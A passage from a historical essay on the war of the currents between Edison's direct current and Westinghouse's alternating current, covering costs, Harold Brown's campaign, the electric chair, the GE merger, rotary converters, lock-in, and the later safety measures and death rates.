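| 0.5 km | $2.70 a lamp | $1.00 | $1.50 to $3.00 |
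| 1 km | $10.60 | $4.00 | $1.60 to $3.10 |
| 2 km | $42 | $16 | $1.90 to $3.40 |
| 5 km | $265 | $99 | $4.20 to $5.70 |

The three-wire system is cheaper up to somewhere between 600 and 900 metres, and alternating current is cheaper beyond that. This estimate leaves out the power lost in the transformers and the heavy 50-volt wiring, which would increase the break-even distance. It also leaves out trenches, which would reduce that distance if only Edison had to dig them. Still, it explains how each company could produce an honest-looking estimate in which its own system was cheaper.

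### What direct current did better

Direct-current generators can share a circuit as long as their voltages match. Alternating-current generators must also reverse their current in step with one another, and Westinghouse's engineers struggled with this. According to the Edison company, the Buffalo station stopped trying to run its generators together in November 1887 and divided its mains so that they could run separately. The next month, Stanley told a meeting of electrical engineers that Westinghouse preferred not to run generators in parallel.

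An Edison station could therefore start up several small generators as the evening load grew and keep others in reserve, while a Westinghouse station depended on a few large ones. In New Orleans, an engine broke down, and soon after it was repaired two generators burned out, leaving some customers without electric light for a week. This account comes from a letter to Johnson, who printed it in the pamphlet and had every reason to choose the worst case he could find.

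Direct current could also charge batteries, which a station could draw on at the evening peak or in a breakdown. It could run motors too, while Westinghouse had no practical alternating-current motor to sell yet. Edison doubted that electric light alone could beat gas, and he chose a business district for his first station partly because he hoped to sell power for motors there. Motors ran in the daytime, when most lamps were off and the generators would otherwise have earned little. According to ETHW, Edison's system made no profit until motors designed by Frank Sprague added this daytime load. By December 1887, Pearl Street had 647 customers, with 15,000 lamps and 150 horsepower of Sprague's motors.

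Edison also had a meter, which measured the zinc that the current carried through a solution from one plate to another. It worked only with direct current, because alternating current keeps reversing and carries the zinc back. The manager of Pearl Street put the meter's error at no more than 1 percent. A company without a meter had to charge a flat rate for each lamp, so its customers had no reason to turn their lamps off.

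### City centres and small towns

Direct current's advantages mattered most in city centers, where a station could supply thousands of lamps and many motors within half a mile. Johnson reported in December 1887 that the New York company was netting nearly $9,000 a month, and the Boston and Detroit companies about $3,000 each. As late as 1896, Charles Steinmetz, the leading theorist of alternating current, still recommended direct current for districts with enough customers and alternating current only where customers were sparse.

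In a small town with scattered customers, direct current could reach only the nearest lamps, and a second station would have needed its own engine, building and staff to serve even fewer lamps. One of Westinghouse's first lines carried 1,000 volts on two copper wires about 5 millimetres thick, as described on insulators.info, an archive of old trade journals. Westinghouse's 1886 trial in Pittsburgh covered three miles at that voltage, according to the Edison Tech Center's *The History of Electrification*. Over that distance, with a 10 percent loss, wires of that thickness could supply about 230 lamps at 1,000 volts, but only two or three at 110 volts.

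Direct current did work in some small towns. Edison opened the first three-wire station with overhead wires in Sunbury, Pennsylvania, in July 1883 (ExplorePAHistory). But Westinghouse soon had stations in places like Greensburgh, Carbondale and Torrington (Electrical Review's *The alternating system by Westinghouse*). Johnson told Edison that without more money, or a high-voltage direct-current system at close to Westinghouse's price, they should accept doing no business in small towns and making little headway in the smaller cities (*Letter from Edward Hibberd Johnson to Thomas Alva Edison*, December 1887).

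### Stations and orders

Westinghouse was catching up quickly in sales, though none of the figures compares the two systems on equal terms. Edison had taken five years to build 121 central stations, a count that *The Battle of the Systems* dates to October 1887. Westinghouse had 68 by the end of that year, after little more than a year of building. But a station could be any size, and the Edison company said at the time that it had done four-fifths of all the incandescent lighting business. Johnson had heard that only 45,000 of the 180,000 lamps Westinghouse had sold were in operation.

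In his paid letter of December 1888, Westinghouse claimed orders for 48,000 lights in October alone, against 44,000 that Edison's company had sold for central stations in a whole year. He was comparing orders with sales, and he had presumably picked a good month. London accounted for 25,000 of the lights ordered, but the remaining 23,000 were still more than half of Edison's annual figure. Thirty-six of Westinghouse's stations had also ordered more equipment, which is better evidence of satisfied buyers than first orders are.

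### Price and reach

Westinghouse gave two reasons for these sales. High voltage brought the price of electric light "within the reach of the multitude", and it let a station distribute current over any area its owners wanted. By the estimate above, Edison's three-wire system cost about one to two dollars a lamp more than alternating current at one kilometre from the station. Edison could have removed this price advantage by cutting his prices to match, or a city that cared about safety could have paid the difference.

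At low voltage, the cost of copper grew with the square of the distance, which limited both the customers a system could serve and the sources of power it could use. Niagara Falls is 26 miles from Buffalo, and sending even 10 kilowatts that far at 110 volts with a 10 percent loss would take about 8,900 tonnes of copper. At a hundred times the voltage, it would take less than one tonne. A household five kilometres from the nearest station could not get Edison's safer system at a price it was likely to pay. Its alternatives to alternating current were kerosene and, where there was a gas main, gas.

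## Why did warnings about danger not stop alternating current?

A city or state could have removed most of alternating current's advantage in price and reach by limiting its voltage. Edison's company and Harold Brown campaigned for such limits between 1888 and 1890 but failed to get them in New York, Ohio or Virginia.

### The first warnings

The Edison Electric Light Company opened the campaign with *A warning*, the pamphlet whose cost figures appear above. It sent copies to newspapers and to its competitors' customers early in 1888. In the first of five "cautions", which was about patents, the company told readers that anyone who bought a competitor's lamps might have to pay damages to Edison. Danger was only the fourth caution and took up about two of more than eighty pages. The company cited a British parliamentary committee that had put the safe limit at 250 to 300 volts. It predicted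 that high-voltage alternating current would soon be "legislated out of existence".

An appendix reprinted newspaper reports of deaths, many of them from arc lights. The company also listed restrictions that others had already imposed. Chicago's inspector had prohibited alternating current for indoor lamps. In November 1887, Boston's fire insurers had required only that transformers stay outside buildings.

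Brown's letter appeared in the *New York Evening Post* on 5 June 1888. Three days later he asked New York's Board of Electrical Control to limit alternating current to 300 volts. In his circular that December, Brown assured readers that the lighting companies would only have to add about twice as much wire as they already had. By the copper rule, cutting the voltage from 1,000 to 300 with the same percentage loss takes eleven times as much copper in total. Brown's figure is roughly right only if the companies let their line losses more than triple. With the same loss and the same copper per lamp, a line could run less than a third as far, so the limit would have removed most of the reason to buy alternating current.

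Brown's own patents were also awkward for him. Hughes notes that they covered running indoor-type lamps on the same high-voltage circuits as arc lights. When a Westinghouse manager wrote to the board about his equipment, Brown replied that he had withdrawn it from sale and had never intended it for homes.

### The electric chair

On 4 June 1888, the day before Brown's letter appeared, New York's governor signed a law replacing hanging with electrocution. The law did not specify whether to use alternating or direct current. *Edison and the Electric Chair* (Essig, 2024) reports that Elbridge Gerry, who led the commission behind the law, had preferred morphine and later testified that Edison's advice changed his mind. Edison opposed capital punishment, but in December 1887 he had written to another commissioner recommending "alternating machines" and naming Westinghouse as their main American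 manufacturer.

A year later, after watching Brown kill the calves and the horse, a committee of New York doctors and lawyers recommended alternating current for executions. In his circular, Brown asked for laws to keep "this executioner's current" out of homes and streets. In March 1889 the state authorized him to buy the generators. Westinghouse objected to the use of his machines for executions, so Thomson-Houston got three used ones by trading their owners new generators. Brown later submitted as evidence in court a drawing of the apparatus with "Westinghouse Electric, Pittsburgh" written on the generator in tiny letters.

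The first prisoner condemned under the law, William Kemmler, appealed with the help of an expensive lawyer, and many newspapers assumed that Westinghouse was paying. At the hearings in July 1889, Edison testified that 1,000 volts of alternating current would kill quickly and without suffering. Carpenter Smith, a Westinghouse manager, testified that he had survived five or six such shocks and that "we don't count a 1,000 volt shock anything in the business". Edison offered him $100 to take a shock of 100 volts, with the money to go to his heirs if necessary, but Smith didn't accept. Franklin Pope, who also worked for Westinghouse and died in an alternating-current accident in 1895, admitted that direct current was probably less dangerous.

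New York executed Kemmler in August 1890. He was still breathing after the first shock, and the executioners had to turn the current on again. The man in charge of the generator estimated that it had delivered about 700 volts, half what the doctors thought they were using. The publicity was terrible for Westinghouse, but any effect on his sales is hard to find. By the trade count of the following February, he had many more central stations than Edison.

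### Brown's letters

On 25 August 1889, the *New York Sun* published 45 letters taken from Brown's office. Hughes considers them authentic, partly because Brown offered a $500 reward for information to convict the thief. They revealed a close working relationship between Brown and Edison's company:

- In February, the company's treasurer, Hastings, in *Letter from Edison Electric Light Co, Frank Seymour Hastings*, gave Brown a list of Missouri officials and asked him to send each of them a pamphlet.
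- In March, Brown was advising the city of Scranton, Pennsylvania, on its arc lights. He learned that a local company planned to install alternating current, recommended a 300-volt limit, and asked Edison for a testimonial to show the mayor. Edison sent one.
- Later that month, Brown asked Edison for $5,000 to help him obtain Westinghouse generators and run a public test of their efficiency. He wrote that the work would be done "apparently by the T.-H. company", meaning Thomson-Houston. He hoped the project would lead the Board of Health to shut off overhead alternating current and would "head off investors".
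- In June, at Edison's request, Kennelly suggested how Brown might answer the argument that electrocution would burn the prisoner. Brown replied on 9 July that he had followed the advice in his testimony that morning.

At the same hearings, Brown denied any connection with the Edison company. A lawyer asked Edison whether Brown had a business connection with him or his company, and Edison answered, "Not that I know of." Both answers were misleading, even if Brown was not on the payroll.

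Thomson-Houston had sold alternating-current equipment since 1887, so opposition to the technology does not explain why it helped Brown. Hughes suggests that it shared Edison's hostility to Westinghouse and was already considering a merger with Edison's company.

Edison's allies also used warnings about danger to compete for particular contracts. In March 1889, Painter was trying to stop a rival group from getting the work of lighting the US Senate, so he asked Johnson to send the committee's chairman a copy of an earlier letter about the dangers of alternating current (*Letter from Uriah Hunt Painter to Edward Hibberd Johnson*).

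### Feeks's death

John Feeks was a lineman for the telegraph company Western Union. On 11 October 1889 he was working among overhead wires near New York's government offices when he took hold of a line that should have been harmless but had touched a high-voltage alternating-current wire many blocks away. The current entered his right hand and left through the steel spikes on his left boot. His body hung in the wires for most of an hour, smoking and giving off sparks, while thousands of people watched, including several of the city's aldermen.

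Nobody established whose current had killed him. But by then Westinghouse had bought the two firms with the most wires in the worst condition, according to Essig, and was resisting efforts to remove or bury the wires.

Three days later, the mayor offered a resolution that the companies were burying their wires too slowly to protect the public. The city moved to cut down dangerous wires. The lighting companies won a temporary injunction and turned off most of their lamps while the case continued. In December a court allowed the city to start cutting. The city had built few of the underground conduits meant to hold the wires, so many streets stayed dark for the rest of the winter.

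Edison's *The Dangers of Electric Lighting* came out in November, while the case was in court. Edison wanted to prohibit alternating current. Failing that, he wanted officials to limit voltage and enforce the limits with inspectors, as New York already did for steam boiler pressure. He admired a British law of 1882 that let a single national body, the Board of Trade, make safety rules for electric lighting. He complained that nobody in New York seemed to know who had the authority to act.

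Westinghouse replied in the magazine's next issue with the arguments about household voltage and streetcar deaths described earlier. In another article in 1890, he proposed a safety law of his own, which would have allowed current into a home only if a transformer separated it from the street mains. Edison's mains ran directly into his customers' houses, so the law would have banned his system. Each man was asking for safety rules that the other's product could not meet.

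### The failed voltage limits

Brown tried to get the New York legislature, the Board of Electrical Control and the Board of Health to adopt his voltage limit for alternating current. He came closest with the health officials. Brown reported in *Letter from Harold P Brown to Thomas Alva Edison* that the experts who tested the city's circuits on 14 October had recommended a limit of 260 volts, lower than his own. The city removed wires but did not adopt the limit.

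Bills to restrict alternating current nearly passed in Ohio and Virginia. Edison went to Richmond in February 1890 to support the Virginia bill before a legislative committee. The bill's opponents pointed out that only two of the fourteen cities and towns in the state that used electricity had bought Edison's system. This argument is the best clue to why the bill failed, though it may not have been the deciding factor.

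The figure could have hurt the bill in two ways. A strict limit might have forced as many as twelve towns to replace equipment they already depended on, though some may have had only arc lights that ran on direct current. The figure also made the bill look like a favor to a company that had lost most of the state's business. It is impossible to tell which mattered more to the legislators.

### Distrust of Edison

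The Sun's letters gave readers good reason to distrust the campaign, and that distrust affected what other experts were willing to say. Managers at Thomson-Houston asked Elihu Thomson to write an article reassuring the public, but he refused because he didn't want people to dismiss his views as self-interested, as they had Edison's. But New York's officials did not ignore the danger. The Health Department tested the circuits at Brown's request seven weeks after the Sun had exposed him.

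Officials could also have learned of the danger from people with an interest in selling alternating current. Thomson, whose company sold it, wrote in a trade magazine that it was "much less safe" than direct current at the same voltage. He wanted to make it safer and keep selling it.

Edison seems to have been sincere about the danger. In 1882, when a humane society representative asked him about slaughtering livestock, he said that one make of alternating-current generator "would kill instantly". As Essig points out, that machine powered only arc lights, which Edison didn't make, and he had no alternating-current competitor in indoor lighting for another four years.

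In November 1886, Edison predicted in a private letter to a colleague that Westinghouse would kill a customer within six months of installing a large system. The letter is also good evidence that he believed the danger was real, because he had no audience to persuade. His prediction was nearly right, since reports from New Orleans that his company reprinted suggest that a Westinghouse system there killed a lineman, rather than a customer, about five months after it opened.

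Edison also gave up sales because of his opinion. His company bought the American rights to a European alternating-current system in 1886, but he had his protest recorded in the company's minutes and kept the system off the market for years. Essig argues that if Edison had cared only about regaining the market, he could have sold both currents, and with his name and experience would have had a good chance of beating Westinghouse.

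But Edison had more than money at stake. He had built his reputation on a safe direct-current system and was very proud to have his name on it. He also feared for the whole industry, and Essig quotes him as saying that killing a customer would be "a bad blow to the business". Late in 1889 he agreed to build an alternating-current generator like Westinghouse's, but only to demonstrate its faults, explaining that "our condemnation of our apparatus would carry with it condemnation of theirs."

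Edison sincerely believed that alternating current was dangerous, and he was largely right. The ban he preferred also suited his company's interests, and he was not candid about how much he was helping Brown.

### A cheaper remedy than a ban

Thomson recommended protective devices, better insulation and underground wires in large cities. These would all have cost money, but they would have let companies keep using high voltage. Chicago and most European cities already required lighting companies to bury high-voltage lines.

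Companies often did not adopt these precautions even when they were available. Thomson-Houston held patents on important safety devices and had expected them to help it compete with Westinghouse. But most of the local lighting companies that bought its systems left the devices out, and few governments required them. Thomson blamed "the general scramble for business". So the law had to require the cheaper remedy too, but a legislator who wanted to reduce deaths could vote for it without permanently depriving anyone of electric light.

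The companies that owned the wires, including Westinghouse's, were the main opponents of burying them. Edison opposed burial too, because he expected the insulation to fail and let the current into telephone and low-voltage wires, which people handled freely. He wrote that the deaths would move to "man-holes, houses, stores, and offices", and that putting a nitroglycerine factory underground would not make it safe.

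Edison was right that the insulation was poor. Thomson agreed that none yet invented was "any too good", and the Health Department's tests found dangerous voltages on underground circuits as well as overhead ones. But Edison needed evidence that leaks from buried wires would kill more people than exposed wires did to show that burying the wires would increase the danger. He gave no death figures from Chicago or any of the European cities that had buried their wires. His comparison with nitroglycerine was also misleading, because an underground explosion can still destroy the building above it, while a pedestrian can't touch a wire under the pavement.

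Inspectors could look for bad insulation, much as they looked for weak boilers. Even Edison came to accept this. In November 1890, after the campaign for a ban had failed, he told a reporter that deaths from high-voltage alternating current would fall to a minimum, "or rather there will be none at all", and that the wires should be subject to strict inspection laws. Cities now routinely run cables at many thousands of volts beneath their streets.

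### The victims

Edison acknowledged that the deaths had been "chiefly confined to employees" of lighting and telegraph companies. The benefits went to everyone who used the light or walked down a lit street. This may have made it easier for companies to treat deaths and injuries as part of the job. Smith described giving fifty cents to an employee whose palm had been burned black by a shock, and telling him to have a large whiskey and see a doctor on the way home. The man drank the whiskey and came back to work.

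Officials had been slow to respond while workers died out of public view. Only days before Feeks died, another lineman had been killed on a pole in Grand Street, without any comparable response. Feeks was a line worker too, so the victims' occupation cannot by itself explain why officials did so little. The difference was that thousands of people saw Feeks die. New York then accepted months of dark streets to get rid of the wires, a substantial sacrifice for safety. This didn't help Edison much, because a company could bury its wires and go on selling alternating current.

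### Dependence on alternating current

Brown seems to have understood that a voltage limit would be easier to get before a town had installed the equipment. In Scranton he was trying to stop a system that a local company was still planning. But Westinghouse was selling systems faster than Brown could lobby against them. By 1889 Westinghouse led the incandescent lighting business, according to a trade magazine that Hughes cites. Each new station had owners who would lose their investment under a 300-volt limit and customers who would lose their light, at least for a while.

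Brown was also losing support within Edison's own business. At a convention in the summer of 1889, the local Edison companies appealed for a system with "higher pressures" that would need less copper. The Edison General Electric Company had just absorbed Edison's manufacturing firms, and its vice president, Samuel Insull, promised the local companies alternating-current equipment within six months. Edison instead worked on a five-wire direct-current system, which proved too complicated.

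A year later Insull wrote to Edison that they were "no further ahead" and pressed him to start on a transformer. Edison gave in, and in August 1890, the month of Kemmler's execution, he and Kennelly were working on an alternating-current transformer for the company to sell.

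## What happened to direct current, and to the danger, after 1892?

In April 1892 Edison General Electric, the company that had absorbed Edison's manufacturing firms, merged with Thomson-Houston to form General Electric. From then on, both large American manufacturers sold alternating-current equipment, so neither had a commercial reason to campaign against it. Direct current remained in use much longer, and New York's electric company supplied it to customers in Manhattan until 2007.

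### The merger

People in Edison's own business had wanted alternating current for some time. His financial backers urged him to explore it from 1886 onward, and in 1888 his factory in Schenectady, New York, tried on a small scale to develop a transformer but failed, according to the Schenectady Digital History Archive. Samuel Dana Greene, a manager who had come to the firm from the electric streetcar business, started a more serious effort. In 1890 he wrote to Edison's laboratory asking about progress on a proposed alternating-current generator. By August 1891 he was helping to lead a joint program with Kennelly, who had spent part of 1888 measuring how much alternating current it took to kill a dog.

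Edison opposed a merger, and wrote in 1889 that there was not "a shadow of reason" for a coalition with Thomson-Houston. But by 1892 he had only his stock and a seat on the board. Wise (2024) recounts in *The Old GE, 1886-1986* that Thomson-Houston's managers took six of the seven top posts in the new company. By Wise's account, its president, the former shoe merchant Charles Coffin, did not care whether customers preferred alternating or direct current.

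General Electric later said the two companies merged because they complemented each other, with Edison's strong in direct current and Thomson-Houston in alternating current. Frederick Fish, a patent lawyer who took part in the negotiations, said the real reason was patents. Each company could block the other with its patents, so customers risked infringement whatever they bought. Wise finds neither explanation sufficient. Both companies were already developing a full line of products, and they could have shared their patents without merging, as General Electric and Westinghouse did a few years later.

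Wise argues that the bankers behind the merger, above all J. P. Morgan, wanted to stop the manufacturers from undercutting one another. Edison General Electric had blamed falling prices for its lower profits in 1891, and General Electric's first annual report did not contain the word "alternating". Wise's objection to the patent explanation shows only that a merger was unnecessary, so Fish may still have been right about what the negotiators had in mind. None of these explanations involves safety, and the bankers do not seem to have been choosing between the currents.

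American manufacturers had also been slow to develop alternating current. Westinghouse ran short of money and suspended work on Tesla's motor in 1890, before he had any motor that could compete with Edison's. When the developers of Niagara Falls were considering how to send power to Buffalo, Westinghouse recommended compressed air.

European engineers solved the problem first. By 1890, according to Wise, AEG in Germany and Oerlikon in Switzerland had built alternating-current motors that could compete with direct-current ones. The next year they sent power 111 miles from a river at Lauffen to an exhibition in Frankfurt, where it ran more powerful alternating-current motors than anyone had yet demonstrated. They used polyphase current, which consists of alternating currents that peak one after another. When these currents flow through coils around the inside of a motor, their combined magnetic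 field rotates and turns the shaft. The motor needs no sliding electrical contacts, which were the least reliable part of a direct-current motor.

Niagara's developers chose polyphase current in May 1893. General Electric was still catching up, and that year someone found copies of Westinghouse blueprints in General Electric's Lynn office. The trial that followed ended in a hung jury.

### The rotary converter

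The first customer to receive Niagara's alternating current, the Pittsburgh Reduction Company (later renamed Alcoa), had to convert it to direct current for the chemical process it used to make aluminum. Buffalo's streetcars and much of the city's lighting also ran on direct current. According to *Thomas Edison, The Battle of the Systems*, the local electric company converted Niagara's current to direct current at 220 volts for lamps and 550 volts for motors.

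The simplest way to do this was to have an alternating-current motor turn a direct-current generator. In 1887 an independent inventor named Charles Bradley combined the two in a single machine, the rotary converter. A station using one worked as follows:

1. A transformer lowers the voltage of the incoming alternating current.
2. The current enters the coils of a rotor through slip rings, which are smooth metal rings that stay in contact with the supply as the rotor turns.
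3. The rotor, which the operator has already brought up to speed, keeps turning in step with the reversals of the supply.
4. At the other end of the rotor, the coils lead to a commutator, a ring divided into separate segments. Whenever the current in a coil reverses, the rotor has turned just far enough to swap that coil's connections to the output.
5. The two reversals cancel out, so the current leaving the machine always flows in the same direction.

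In a rotary converter, much of the energy passes straight through the coils without turning into motion and back again, so the machine could be smaller and lighter than a separate motor and generator of the same capacity. It could also run in reverse, turning direct current into alternating.

Bradley's lawyer thought the idea too obvious to patent, but the lawyer's partner applied anyway and got the patent. In Wise's account, Thomson-Houston acquired it in 1890, and it passed to General Electric in the merger. Westinghouse's leading designer, Benjamin Lamme, developed better converters, then discovered that his company's rival owned the patent.

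The economists Paul David and Julie Ann Bunn call a device of this kind a gateway technology, meaning one that lets otherwise incompatible systems work together. Their 1991 paper, *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux*, examines how the rotary converter helped alternating current expand and push out direct current between 1890 and 1910. It did so even though it also helped owners of direct-current networks. An owner could close the expensive steam plant downtown, buy power from a large alternating-current station on the outskirts, and keep every cable, lamp and motor.

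But the new generators and long lines were all alternating, so direct current carried power only on the last stretch to the customer. The converter worked in both directions, but it helped alternating current more, because only alternating current could go through a transformer and travel cheaply over long distances. Once a company bought or generated all its power as alternating current, it had to pay for a converter and people to run it in each direct-current district. It could save that money by persuading the customers there to switch.

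Edison's company had an early chance to move in this direction. According to ETHW, Frank Sprague, whose motors made Edison's stations profitable, suggested in 1886 that the company use substations to avoid the cost of building so many separate power plants. If Edison had been willing to use alternating current between the plant and the substation, his company might have been the first to sell the combination most large cities ended up with.

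### Could direct current have won?

Economists call it lock-in when past adoption makes it too costly to switch to another technology, even a better one. The usual example is the typewriter's key layout, which *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made famous. If the war of the currents was a case of lock-in, a few early chance events could have given the victory to direct current.

Lock-in is part of a broader idea called path dependence. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, defines a path-dependent process as a random process whose long-run distribution of outcomes depends on its own history. In some random processes, the starting point eventually stops affecting the outcome. Others have two or more end states that they cannot leave, and events along the way determine which one they reach. David insists that a path-dependent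 outcome need not be inefficient. The better technology can win even when the outcome depends on early events, so showing that history mattered does not show that the wrong system won.

A simple model shows what direct current would have needed. Suppose a town values alternating current at *a* and direct current at *d* on their own merits. It also gains a benefit *k* for every station that already uses the system it chooses, because a common system brings cheaper parts and more experienced engineers. If A stations already use alternating current and D use direct current, the town will choose direct current when

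d + k × D > a + k × A

which is the same as

D − A > (a − d) / k

At the end of 1887 Edison led by 53 stations, 121 to 68. A town would then have chosen direct current unless alternating current was better for it by more than 53*k*. Each such choice would have widened the lead and made the next town more likely to choose direct current, eventually locking it in.

Edison's head start did not win the market for direct current, because alternating current's advantage was too large in many towns. By February 1891 Westinghouse had 323 stations to Edison's 202. These totals are weak evidence about city centers, where direct current was often cheaper and kept attracting customers on its merits. The rotary converter then made Edison's head start matter even less. Once an alternating-current station could supply direct-current motors and lamps, a town lost less by choosing a different system from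 its neighbors, so *k* fell. As *k* approaches zero, the lead direct current needs to overcome a disadvantage grows without limit.

Alternating current looked vulnerable at times. American work on better motors stalled between 1888 and 1890, and Westinghouse's company was in financial trouble. But if it had failed, Thomson-Houston would still have sold alternating current in America, and the European firms were ahead of both. Direct current needed a cheap way to change voltage, and engineers did not have a good one until the electronics of the twentieth century. Without it, direct current might have kept the city market for longer, but it seems unlikely to have won the market for long-distance power.

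Regulation and local politics delayed alternating current in Britain. *The Battle of the Systems* reports that fear of shocks led to strict regulation, which hindered alternating current in North America and stopped its spread in Britain for a time. In 1888 the engineer Sebastian Ferranti built a huge station at Deptford, outside London, to send out alternating current at 10,000 volts. London's municipal governments preferred to keep their own small networks, which denied him the market he needed and left their customers with an expensive, inefficient supply. In the 1920s Parliament had to create a national board to build a grid, partly because electricity had become cheaper in the United States.

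### The slow retreat

Paserba and Cunningham (2024), in *DC Survival*, call the collapse of direct current around 1890 a myth, though popular histories often describe it. They divide the electricity business of the time into local distribution, electric railways and long-distance transmission. Alternating current was immediately accepted only in long-distance transmission, and even there it competed with direct-current schemes.

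*The Battle of the Systems* uses annual accounts in British, German and American trade journals to show that alternating current had little effect on commercial supply until the late 1890s. Sales of both currents then grew quickly. Streetcars were the profitable part of the business during the 1890s, and their motors ran on direct current because it gave a strong pull from a standstill and good control of speed. Elevators needed both too. According to ETHW, direct current remained the main supply for city customers for about three decades after 1896.

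But much of this direct current lacked the low voltage that had made Edison's system safe. Streetcar lines typically used about 600 volts, often on bare wires above the street. By the earlier calculation for damp skin, such a wire would send 300 milliamperes through a person, twice the threshold for fibrillation in a long shock.

Utilities began to move toward alternating current around 1900, as its motors improved. By 1920 most found their substations too expensive and were converting customers to alternating current. The New York Edison Company was the last large utility to begin converting, in 1928. In January 1998 its successor, Consolidated Edison, still had 4,600 direct-current customers. By 2006 it had 60, and it ended the service on 14 November 2007. Anyone who still needed direct current got a rectifier, an electronic device that converts alternating current to direct current inside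 the building.

The end of this story is a better example of lock-in than the beginning. Many of the remaining customers had elevators with direct-current motors, and replacing a working motor cost more than continuing to power it. They kept direct current long after it had stopped being a sensible choice for a new building.

### Direct current's return

Direct current has since returned to long-distance transmission, the market it lost first. Power companies now use it for some of the world's longest transmission lines and for long underground and undersea cables. Cables store electric charge. Alternating current has to charge and discharge a cable many times a second, which uses up part of its carrying capacity, while direct current charges it only once. Electronic converters at each end connect the line to the alternating-current grid. The largest systems run at up to 1,100,000 volts,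 about 5,000 times the voltage of Edison's street mains.

Computers have brought direct current back indoors. Chips run on it, so a data center fed with alternating current has to convert the supply, and each conversion wastes some power. In May 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced a design that would supply racks of servers with direct current at 800 volts, up from about 54, starting in 2027, partly to use less copper. The rule that limited Edison's stations applies here too: for the same power, distance and percentage loss, the copper needed falls with the square of the voltage. Going from 54 to 800 volts would therefore cut it by a factor of about 220. The real saving is much smaller, because a conductor that thin would overheat.

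In both cases engineers chose direct current to save power or materials, and they use it at voltages Edison would have wanted to prohibit.

### Making alternating current safer

Cities and companies made electricity safer by controlling where the current could go. New York, for example, ordered its wires buried after Feeks's death. Burial and better insulation kept high voltage away from linemen and pedestrians, but did not protect against faults inside buildings.

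Fire insurers had begun working on that problem before Edison opened his first station. In 1881 the New York Board of Fire Underwriters published rules for installing electric wiring, and insurers charged lower premiums for buildings that met them. British engineers wrote similar rules in 1882. In 1897 American professional organizations agreed on the National Electrical Code, which became the basis for later government regulations. Underwriters Laboratories, a new organization that tested electrical equipment, published a list of approved devices in 1898. An owner could then buy a switch or a socket without having to judge its safety, and an insurer could check for approved parts.

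The fire insurers' rules dealt first with fire, because a bad connection could burn down a building they had insured, while a lineman's death cost them nothing.

Edison's campaign may have slowed this work. Political Capitalism's *Edison to Enron* cites a biography of Elihu Thomson for the claim that the campaign confused the public, and even insurance companies, about what was safe. The account is secondhand and hostile to Edison, but the claim is plausible. The Edison company wanted a low voltage limit, and an insurer who accepted its argument would have had little reason to write careful rules for high voltage. But Edison had already made one of the most useful contributions to safety. The fuse he designed for Pearl Street became standard in electrical installations of every kind, including those that ran on alternating current.

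Grounding, or connecting part of the electrical system to the earth, kept street current out of the house when a transformer failed. Thomson spent a year working out his version, according to Political Capitalism, but most of his company's customers did not install it. Grounding later protected people from faulty appliances too. If a live wire comes loose inside a washing machine with a grounded metal case, the current runs to earth and blows the fuse or trips the circuit breaker.

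Even with fuses and grounding, a small current could still kill someone, because a house fuse carries many amperes before it melts and a twentieth of an ampere can be fatal. A ground-fault circuit interrupter compares the current going out on one wire with the current returning on the other. If about five milliamperes are missing, some current must be escaping, perhaps through a person, and the device cuts off the supply within a fraction of a second. Five milliamperes is just under the level at which the most sensitive people cannot let go of a live wire. The American code began to require these devices around 1970, first near swimming pools and outdoors, and later in bathrooms and kitchens.

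| Measure | When it began | Main danger it reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers' wiring rules | 1881 | Fires in buildings |
| Fuses | 1882 | Fires from overloaded or crossed wires |
| Grounding of transformers | Late 1880s, but rare at first | Street current entering the house |
| Burial of New York's wires | 1889 | Shocks to linemen and pedestrians |
| National code and approved devices | 1897 and 1898 | Fires and shocks from bad wiring or equipment |
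| Ground-fault interrupters | About 1970 | Shocks through a person to earth |

None of these measures made household current harmless. American homes now use alternating current at 120 volts, which would drive 60 milliamperes through the damp-skinned person in the earlier calculation. That is above the threshold for fibrillation in a long shock, and more than twice what Westinghouse's 50-volt lamps would have delivered. By the same test, the modern supply is also more dangerous than Edison's 110 volts of direct current, and homes depend on the precautions around it for safety.

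### Death rates

Deaths per person are a poor guide to the early danger, because so few people had electricity. Brown counted 42 deaths from electric lighting in 1888, when the United States had about 60 million people, which is 0.7 deaths per million. The rate was much higher in New York, which had far more wires. High-voltage lines killed at least five people there in the last four months of 1889, according to the Thomas Edison Papers. The city had about 1.5 million people, so the rate was about 10 deaths per million a year. This was an unusually bad period, but the tally of 25 deaths in two years gives a similar rate, about 8 per million a year.

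Around 1980, when nearly every American home had electricity, accidental electrocution killed roughly a thousand people a year, or four to five per million. It now kills a few hundred a year, or about one per million. That national rate is close to Brown's figure for 1888, even though almost everyone now lives and works around electrical wires. Americans also use about twice as much electricity as they did in 1980, so deaths per unit of electricity are about a sixth of what they were. The fall since the 1880s must be far larger, although nobody then recorded national electricity sales or all the deaths.

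It is hard to say how much each measure contributed. Ground-fault interrupters came too late to explain any improvement before about 1970, but the decline since 1980 fits their gradual spread through new and renovated houses. This is only suggestive, because over the same years appliance makers improved their insulation, employers tightened their safety rules and more people learned to restart a stopped heart. Burying the wires probably explains much of the early improvement in New York, since most of the victims there had been workers or passersby who touched overhead wires. The codes and testing laboratories worked mainly by getting companies and builders to use existing precautions, so it makes little sense to credit them separately from fuses, insulation and grounding.

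### The cost of adopting first

Americans adopted alternating current before they had made it safe, and some people died as a result. The 1890 tally of 116 deaths, 44 of them from alternating current, gives a rough idea of how many. Even by the higher estimate of about 200, the first decade's toll would be in the low hundreds. Buried wires and better insulation would have prevented some of these deaths, but not all, because linemen would still have had to work on live equipment.

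Delays in protection became far deadlier once everyone had electricity. If Americans around 1980 had been as well protected as they are now, roughly 700 fewer people might have died each year. At that rate, a ten-year delay would mean up to 7,000 more deaths, many times the number killed in the 1880s. This is an upper limit, because some of the decline in deaths had other causes. It also includes deaths that no law of 1890 could have prevented, since nobody had yet invented the ground-fault interrupter.

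Waiting for electricity would also have harmed people, because they would have kept using gas and kerosene. Both caused fires, and gas could also suffocate people in their sleep. Political Capitalism compares a ban on alternating current to banning cars in favor of bicycles and horse-drawn carriages. That is a reasonable argument against Edison's ban, but it does not excuse the companies that sold high voltage without precautions they already had. With those precautions, customers would have paid somewhat more, and some small towns would have waited longer for a system they could afford.

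## When has the safer technology won?

Edison's low-voltage system lost most of its market even though it was safer. But George Westinghouse, who beat him, had made his first fortune from a safety device, an air brake for trains. He patented it in 1869, and railroads bought it years before he sold any electrical equipment.

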